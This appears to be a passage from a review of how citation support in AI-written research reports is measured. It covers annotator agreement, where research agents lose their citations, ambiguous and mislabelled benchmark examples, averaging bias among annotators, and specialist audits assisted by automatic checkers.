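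Much of the disagreement involved Elicit, an AI research assistant whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Excluding Elicit's claims raised agreement to 75% on claims and 81% on citations. This suggests that part of the problem was unclear writing, which Rashkin and colleagues would have screened out before anyone looked at a source. However, a judge model is also wrong to accept a claim that people can't understand. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often two researchers agreed on the same claim in this test, so it's unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the model's errors.

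Hirsch and colleagues set people a harder task by also asking them to identify what had gone wrong. Two annotators independently labelled the same 50 sentences and agreed with a kappa of 0.71. A third settled their disagreements. The automatic method matched the human labels for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62.

Annotators don't necessarily agree more on specialist subjects. Kartáč and colleagues had three people with veterinary training judge each of 4,068 claims against the excerpts cited for it. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.623, just below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

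The veterinary study also gives dangerous claims more weight. Each claim gets a rating h from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to a patient), based on what could happen if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. The score is

score = 1 − (sum of h^2.426 over unsupported claims) / (sum of h^2.426 over all claims).

The exponent makes a claim rated 5 count about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. In a passage with one claim at each level, an unsupported drug dose rated 5 would cut the score to about 0.50, while an unsupported remark rated 1 would leave it at 0.99. Ordinary recall would be 80% in both cases. The weighting is sensible for medicine, but it depends on ratings of potential harm, which people found even harder to make consistently (alpha = 0.467).

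### Where research agents lose their citations

A research agent usually divides its work among several models. *Searchers* find and summarise pages, *researchers* write notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the notes into a report. These models may therefore rewrite a claim several times before a reader sees it. Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences back through these steps to find where the errors began.

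Their method compares each sentence with the material that the model received, not with the original web pages. It first looks for passages in that material that support the sentence, then checks whether those passages have citations and whether the sentence keeps them. This separates four types of error, which the bridge's length and dates can illustrate:

- *Hallucination*: the orchestrator gives a length of 310 metres, and nothing in the notes supports it.
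- *Uncited input reliance*: the notes give the length without a source, and the orchestrator uses it anyway.
- *Uncited output*: the notes cite a survey for the length, and the orchestrator leaves out the citation.
- *Insufficient citations*: the closing and reopening dates come from two pages, and the orchestrator cites only one.

If the sentence passes these tests, the method moves back to the model that wrote the supporting passage and repeats them. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original page.

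In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations. A recall of 58.7% means that 41.3% of the sentences needing a citation lacked an adequate one. If the traced errors are typical, only about 13% of all the sentences needing a citation contained a hallucination, while roughly twice as many had support in the material the model was using but lacked an adequate citation.

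MS-Agent had much lower recall, but only about 11% of its errors were hallucinations. Its recall was low partly because it sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't open. Hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors. It often cited a real source for an invented statistic, which is a much more serious fault than a missing link.

The method probably overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors, because it starts with the finished report and stops at the first error. If a researcher model invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped the citation beside it, the method would count only the dropped citation. AI-Q's researcher model made mistakes in 71% of the sentences sampled from its notes, compared with 31% for the orchestrator, so many of the researcher model's errors could have gone uncounted. The same effect could make hallucinations in MS-Agent look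 rarer than they are.

Models made far fewer mistakes when they worked from one page at a time. The error rate for AI-Q's single-page excerpts was 3.8%, compared with 62% for its summaries of several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. Each recall figure has a standard error of three or four points, so the evidence that recall improved is modest.

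### Outdated, disputed and one-sided sources

An answer can have perfect recall and precision and still mislead, because both depend only on whether the cited pages support its statements. Suppose someone asks whether the Harrow Bridge repairs will last. The answer accurately quotes and cites an interview with one engineer who thinks they will, but leaves out two inspection reports that conclude they won't. Every statement in that answer is supported, as it would be in an answer that cited a safety guideline its publisher had since withdrawn.

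Liu, Zhang and Liang accept that their measures don't establish whether a statement is true. They aim to let readers check where the statement comes from and decide whether to trust it. On this view, attribution and source quality are separate measurements, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) provides some evidence for separating the task of finding the right sources from that of representing them accurately. It tested a small research agent both with sources the agent had found and with the correct sources for each question. When the model could see more of the sources' text, the cited pages supported 58% of its cited claims, whichever set of sources it had.

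Combining the measurements into one score can hide why it is low. The "Evidence" score in *CompareDR* covers both the quality of a report's sources and how well they support its claims. ChatGPT Deep Research, running on GPT-6, scored 86 out of 100, and Qwen Deep Research scored 40. A developer couldn't tell from that score alone whether to improve Qwen's search or its writing.

Some problems with source quality are easy to test. One task in *CompareDR* allowed only research from before May 2024, and one report cited a study by year only. Wu and colleagues' system found that the study was published on 27 September 2024 and lowered the report's score on the time limit, even though the study could have supported the claim.

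Disputes are harder to detect because the evidence may lie outside the answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang let annotators record that a page both supports and refutes a statement, or that two cited pages contradict each other. Neither option reveals a dispute if the answer cites only one side. To find the two missing inspection reports, a checker would have to search for evidence against the answer, even though every citation had passed.

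## Why annotators disagree and make mistakes

Researchers usually test an automatic checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so mistakes in those labels can make a good checker look bad. But two people can label a claim differently without either making a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *human label variation*, in which people choose different labels for valid reasons, from *annotation error*, in which someone chooses a label for an invalid reason.

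Suppose three annotators check the claim "The Harrow Bridge was shut all summer" against the news item, in which the bridge closes on 3 March and reopens on 3 September. Ana accepts the claim because she takes summer to mean June to August. Ben rejects it because he thinks summer lasts until late September. Carla rejects it because she misreads the reopening date as 3 July. Ana and Ben disagree for valid reasons, but Carla has made an error, even though her label matches Ben's.

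Labels alone can't separate errors from valid variation, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators explain every label. For 500 pairs of short texts, the annotators decided whether one text entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations blind and judged which were valid. They made 7,732 judgements on 1,933 explanations. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for telling errors from valid variation, but it did worse than people. A mistake that all four annotators shared would pass the review as valid.

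### Ambiguous and mislabelled examples

Seo and colleagues looked for both problems in their examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. A language model that saw only the statements had already removed about 42% of them as unclear or unverifiable. In samples of 100 statements, the model rejected 6 from one benchmark and 85 from another. The researchers also removed statements that nearly copied their documents and then balanced the labels, which left 1,749 examples.

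Four language models compared each remaining statement with its document. In 40% of the examples, at least one model's verdict differed from the benchmark's label. Another model assessed, in three separate checks, whether the explanations behind these verdicts were complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples. Two of the researchers read each one and recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

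The two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples in the first round. In 106 cases, neither saw anything debatable, yet they reached opposite conclusions about the reasoning. The researchers reviewed these cases again to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. In the final count, 159 examples were ambiguous, the benchmark had mislabelled 117, and the model had got 68 wrong. So when a model disagreed with a label and its explanation passed all three checks, the model was clearly wrong only about 20% of the time.

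The ambiguous examples make up 9.1% of the 1,749 and the mislabelled ones 6.7%. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the original benchmarks, because the team had filtered and balanced the examples first. The true rates among the 1,749 could be higher, since no person inspected a label that all four models accepted. On the other hand, the annotators read a model's argument before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT. Both could have made them more likely to side with the model against the benchmark.

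The researchers sorted the ambiguous examples by their main cause.

| Type of ambiguity | Share (%) | Example | What readers may disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7 | The document discusses a photographer called Richardson, and the statement names Terry Richardson. | Whether they are the same person |
| Linguistic | 29.6 | A betting company calls its tweet a joke and says it meant no offence. The statement is that the company apologised. | Whether this was an apology |
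| Knowledge | 20.1 | The document and the statement use different names, "United" and "Red Devils", for a football club. | Whether to assume that readers know the nickname |
| Numerical | 10.1 | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the statement gives "around 198 pounds". | Whether rounding is acceptable |
| Other | 2.5 | – | – |

The numerical example doesn't seem ambiguous, because "around" allows this kind of rounding. In the other three, annotators may still disagree after reading more carefully, but a written rule might help them agree. For instance, the instructions could allow annotators to accept a surname if everything else in the document fits the person. That would make the labels more consistent, but it wouldn't show that an annotator who wanted the full name had been careless.

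Seo and colleagues ranked nine automatic checkers by macro-F1. Correcting the mislabelled examples and removing the ambiguous ones changed the ranking. The table shows the top five before these changes.

| Checker | Score and rank before | Score and rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
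| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

Under the new labels, MiniCheck, the small specialised model, fell behind three larger general-purpose models. These labels are probably better than the old ones, but the relabelling method favours the models that rose. A label could change only if one of four general-purpose models had given a different verdict, so other models with similar reasoning were likely to gain. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

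The same selection affects the scores on the ambiguous examples alone, where o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels. Each of these examples was included because a model's verdict had differed from its label, so low scores were to be expected. How often two models agree is a better sign of ambiguity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear examples and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

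### How well annotators agree on attribution

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators for the task and collected five judgements on each output. The table shows how well people agreed on whether the source supported an output they could understand. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, also rated 50 examples from each of two tasks and discussed their answers until they agreed.

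| Output | Annotators with each other: alpha | Pairs agreeing (%) | Annotators with experts: alpha | Pairs agreeing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.69 | 89 | 0.61 | 86 |
| Answers to questions in a conversation | 0.76 | 89 | 0.54 | 78 |
| Replies in open-ended conversation | 0.79 | 88 | – | – |
| Descriptions of tables | 0.74 | 92 | – | – |

The annotators' agreement with each other was high enough for tentative conclusions but below the level considered reliable. They agreed less with the experts, who were generally stricter. Some of the agreement among the annotators may therefore come from habits they picked up together.

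Most disagreements between annotators and experts over whether a source supported a conversational answer were about names, as in the case of John Mayer's charity fund. The annotators could also be strict about names. Three of the five rejected an answer about an award won by Ann Veneman because its document mentioned only "she" and "veneman", which left her identity in doubt. Rashkin and colleagues had to set standards for names in their instructions, such as when a source must give both a first and a last name.

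A three-to-two vote, as in the Veneman case, is weak evidence of what a larger group would decide. If 60% of suitable readers would accept a claim, a majority of five readers chosen at random would still reject it about 32% of the time. The published label would then depend heavily on which five readers were chosen.

### Several labels or one

Some researchers conclude that datasets should keep all the labels. Rashkin and colleagues reduced their five judgements to a majority verdict for simplicity, but suggested that other users separate unanimous cases from split ones. They argue that annotators unavoidably draw on their own knowledge of the world, citing Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). Seo and colleagues point to *AmbiFC* (2024), a dataset for checking ambiguous claims against evidence, as a useful reference for testing models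 on such claims.

One argument for keeping several labels is that annotators differ in stable ways. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied the four annotators from the *VariErr* dataset. Agreement between pairs of annotators was low, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.41, and one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others. They trained a program to identify the annotator from labels and explanations. It was right 57.3% of the time given one annotation and 96.4% given the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing.

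Random slips wouldn't produce such a recognisable pattern. But an annotator can be consistently wrong, for example by always overlooking dates. The program could also have relied partly on writing style, because the annotators' explanations differed in length and in how often they used words such as "may".

A second argument is that people on both sides of a split are often confident. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators label 225 pairs of texts, explain each label and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 on the 105 pairs where all five agreed, and still 4.67 on the 39 that split three to two. Riedler and colleagues suggest that these annotators confidently held competing interpretations. That is plausible, although people can be just as confident when they misread a text.

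Giving annotators fuller evidence didn't reliably reduce their disagreement. They first judged the second text in each pair against a photograph's caption, and later against the photograph itself. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85. Agreement can also be misleading. The researchers compared 850 sets of explanations from the 170 pairs where the pattern of disagreement changed. In 157 of those sets, an annotator had kept the same label for a different reason.

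The main reasons for using one label are practical. An editor has to print a sentence, change it or cut it, and a benchmark needs a way to judge whether a checker was right. Keeping every label also preserves annotators' errors. In the example about the closed bridge, a tally of one vote for "supported" and two for "not supported" would count Carla's misreading as a legitimate view.

A dataset can meet both needs by storing each annotator's label and reason, then publishing one verdict with the rule behind it. For the bridge, the verdict might be "supported, if summer means June to August". An editor can simply replace "all summer" with the dates.

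### Accepting a summary with one bad sentence

Annotators who give one label to a whole summary have to combine their impressions of its sentences. Under the conjunctive rule, a summary fails if any sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* tests whether annotators follow that rule.

One summary of the Harrow Bridge item reads: "The bridge closed in March 2025. Inspectors had found cracks in two cables. It reopened in October." The source supports the first two sentences and contradicts the last, so their labels are 1, 1 and 0. The minimum label is 0, so an annotator who follows the conjunctive rule rejects the summary. The mean is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67, so an annotator who only needs most of the summary to be right accepts it.

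Most benchmarks provide only one human label per summary, so the researchers had five open language models judge each sentence, then took the minimum and the mean of each model's verdicts for each summary. They measured how strongly the minimum and the mean each correlated with the human labels.

The test is easiest to understand with a perfect model. If annotators always followed the conjunctive rule, the minimum would match every human label, giving a correlation of 1. The mean's correlation would be lower, at about 0.89 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being supported. So if the mean fits the human labels at least as well as the minimum does, the annotators probably weren't following the rule.

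Model errors complicate the test because they affect the minimum more than the mean. A model that wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences will flag at least one sentence in 27% of fully supported three-sentence summaries. One false flag lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only from 1 to 0.67. The researchers therefore calculated how high a model's error rate could be on each benchmark before the test stopped working.

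A reviewer also checked some suspicious summaries by hand. A summary was suspicious if its human label was "faithful" but all five models had flagged at least one sentence. The reviewer looked at up to 25 of these from each benchmark and judged the sentences that all five models had flagged.

| Benchmark | Models for which the mean fitted better | Suspicious summaries among those labelled faithful (%) | Flagged sentences that the reviewer found unfaithful |
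|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14 | 24 of 27 |

The two benchmarks with the clearest results are the least suitable for the test. HaluEval labels 10,000 original summaries from a news dataset as faithful and 10,000 altered versions as hallucinated. These labels follow from how HaluEval was built, so they don't show how annotators combine their impressions. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions, which the software often split into fragments. The researchers could use only 28 of the 61 sentences they sampled from it to check the models' accuracy.

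*Averaging Bias* also overstates the evidence that the models were accurate enough. The main text puts every model's error rate, including its margin of uncertainty, below the limit for the test. But on AggreFact-CNN, where the limit is 17.5%, the appendix shows every model's margin extending to at least 22%. The models' actual error rates there could therefore be too high for the test to work. A weak result also doesn't rule out averaging by the annotators. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

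The manual review is more convincing. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful, so some summaries with positive labels clearly contain errors. The reviewer didn't see the models' verdicts, but labeled only sentences that all five models had flagged, so anyone who knew the procedure could guess the verdicts.

An annotator who accepts a passage with a wrong date may have missed the error or noticed and forgiven it, and a confirmed labeling mistake doesn't establish which happened. Clearer instructions might help annotators who forgive errors, while those who miss them need a task that makes each sentence harder to skip.

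The problem also occurs within single sentences. The researchers repeated the test on two datasets in which people had labelled individual sentences, using a model to split each sentence into about five claims. The mean fitted the human labels better for all five models on both datasets. False flags are especially likely to affect this comparison, because there are more claims to flag by mistake. The researchers inspected 20 sentences that people had accepted and all five models had flagged, and confirmed an error in nine. One of the nine reported unanimous support for a resolution, but the source had only "the ayes have it". Seo and colleagues found a language model making the same mistake with the words "motion carries".

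All five models had faulted between 10% and 14% of the accepted sentences. If about half of those contain a real error, then about one in twenty accepted sentences does. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 inspected cases.

### Specialists who miss errors

Specialists might miss fewer errors than trained annotators without a background in the subject. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with doctoral students in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each had published as first author on the topics they checked. The students proposed research questions, received AI-written reports on them and chose the three they felt most confident about checking. They then judged 40 important or risky claims per report against the wider literature, not just the pages that the report cited.

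About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made unsupported test claims by introducing an error into a sentence from a report, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. For supported ones, they chose narrow claims that clearly matched their citations. The specialists knew that the tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Annotators judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. This figure depends heavily on the mix of claims. Of the 143 test claims, 120 contained inserted errors, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%.

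The specialists missed between 28% and 47% of the 120 inserted errors. The exact share is unknown because the published score combines supported claims and inserted errors. That score, 60.8%, means 87 correct verdicts out of 143. If the specialists accepted all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 errors. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87.

The specialists would probably be right more often about a real report, where fewer claims are wrong. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. Specialists who accepted every supported claim and caught 53% of the errors would judge about 87% of those claims correctly, but still miss nearly half of the errors. For an editor who wants to keep errors out of print, the share of errors missed matters more than the share of claims judged correctly.

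These failures seem to have been mistakes rather than valid differences of interpretation. When Huang and colleagues later explained how they had made the test claims, the specialists confirmed 99.3% of the intended verdicts. People may agree more readily once they know the expected answer, but inserted errors also leave less room for interpretation than phrases such as "all summer".

The length of the task probably contributed to annotators' mistakes. In a pilot study, a single hard claim could take hours to check, and annotators' attention declined over a long session. Adding a second annotator helped less than expected because one from even a slightly different specialism tended to defer to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

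### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training probably makes annotators more consistent. Agreement on which Copilot sentences were verifiable rose over two practice rounds, and Rashkin and colleagues saw a similar improvement with news summaries. A project lead on the annotators' team rated 67% of the sampled judgements as good in the first batch, then 87%, 94% and finally 100%, but the first figure comes from about five judgements. Measured quality on descriptions of tables, where the samples were much larger, fell from 100% to 94%.

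The annotators' average time on a conversational answer also fell from 137 seconds to 73 during the main study, which could reflect greater skill or less careful reading.

**Confidence labels** are more useful for finding disagreement than error. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, annotators were less confident about the pairs of texts they disagreed on, so low ratings can help a project decide which items need a second look. The labels would have been little use with the specialists in *DeepFact*, who were confident and often wrong.

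Rashkin and colleagues credit hiding the source at first with keeping annotators strict, but they don't report a comparison with annotators who could see the source from the start. The step takes little effort, so it is worth doing. Even with it, the annotators were less strict than the experts about unclear summaries, and it can't prevent mistakes that people make after they see the source.

If annotators forgive or overlook bad sentences, an obvious fix is to ask for a verdict on every sentence. *Averaging Bias* makes a good case for this, but the researchers didn't have the same people label the same summaries both sentence by sentence and as a whole, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Errors inside sentences that annotators accepted suggest that long sentences need splitting too. Annotators should still judge the whole summary at the end, because supported sentences in the wrong order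 can mislead.

When annotators write down their reasons, another person can tell Ben's reading of "summer" from Carla's misreading of a date. Rashkin and colleagues required written reasons in their pilot study and used them to find common mistakes and improve the instructions. Writing reasons takes time, however. Annotators spent an average of 687 seconds on each summary in the pilot and 308 at the start of the main study, when they no longer had to write reasons, though some of that drop came from practice. If there isn't time to write reasons for everything, annotators could write them during training and whenever they disagree.

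A verdict is easier to review when the annotator has marked the sentences behind it. When Huang and colleagues tested their automatic checker on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, they could compare each disputed label with the sentences the annotators had marked. They found disputes harder to settle on ExpertQA, another benchmark, which has no such record. Neither test shows that marking evidence makes the original verdict more accurate. Highlights that someone else has added could even cause mistakes by drawing the annotator's attention away from a qualification elsewhere in the document.

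### Auditing disputed labels with a model's help

The largest measured improvement came from having people review disputed labels. After the specialists in *DeepFact* had labelled the claims alone, Huang and colleagues ran an automatic checker on the same claims. When the checker disagreed with a label, it had to give its own verdict and argue for it with evidence. The specialist then decided whether the label or the checker's verdict was better supported. The researchers told the specialists that both the checker and the specialists' own labels contained mistakes.

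Huang and colleagues repeated the audit twice with stronger checkers. Accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. They conclude that specialists are much more reliable as auditors than as unaided annotators. However, the study had no comparison group that reread the claims without a model, so some of the gain may have come from a second look or from growing familiarity with the reports.

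Help from a model can also lead people astray. The table converts the published percentages for the first audit into numbers of test claims.

| Specialist's first verdict | Model's verdict | Specialist's verdict after the audit | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
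| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The model was wrong about 23 claims that the specialist had judged correctly, and the specialist changed four of those verdicts because of its arguments. The model also led the specialist to correct 32 mistaken verdicts, so the benefit was much larger than the bias. That balance depends on the model, which judged 73% of the test claims correctly. It could be worse with a model that is too lenient, as the judge of citations in AI-written reports was, because its arguments would mostly encourage people to accept unsupported claims.

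It also matters whether annotators judge a claim before they see the model's output. *DeepFact* had specialists record their own verdicts before they saw the model's, which made it possible to count how often they then changed their minds. Seo and colleagues showed annotators the model's reasoning from the start, so its influence on them can't be measured.

The 16 claims that both sides got wrong are a harder problem because the audit concentrates on disagreements, so a mistake that a specialist and a model share can stay in the dataset indefinitely. Better models reduced the number of mistakes in later rounds. But if people and models tend to miss the same errors, their agreement will make the labels look more reliable than they are.

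Reviewing only disagreements can also overstate the checker's accuracy. On SciFact, the automatic checker's measured accuracy was 84.6%. Huang and colleagues examined the cases where it disagreed with the benchmark, found many of the labels doubtful, and raised their estimate to 94.7%. This kind of review can only raise the score, because it leaves out cases where the checker and the benchmark agree on a wrong answer.

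Huang and colleagues' own benchmark may favor their checker, because versions of that checker raised many of the objections that shaped the final labels. The checker scored 83.4% on the benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to the reasoning of the models involved, and they plan to have experts audit it again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

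The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test set, the three audits took 34.5% of the experts' time, less than the original labelling, and the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round. In a simulation, reviewing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 90.9% from reviewing them all. A project could use the time saved to check a random sample of undisputed labels, which is the only way to find mistakes that people and models share.
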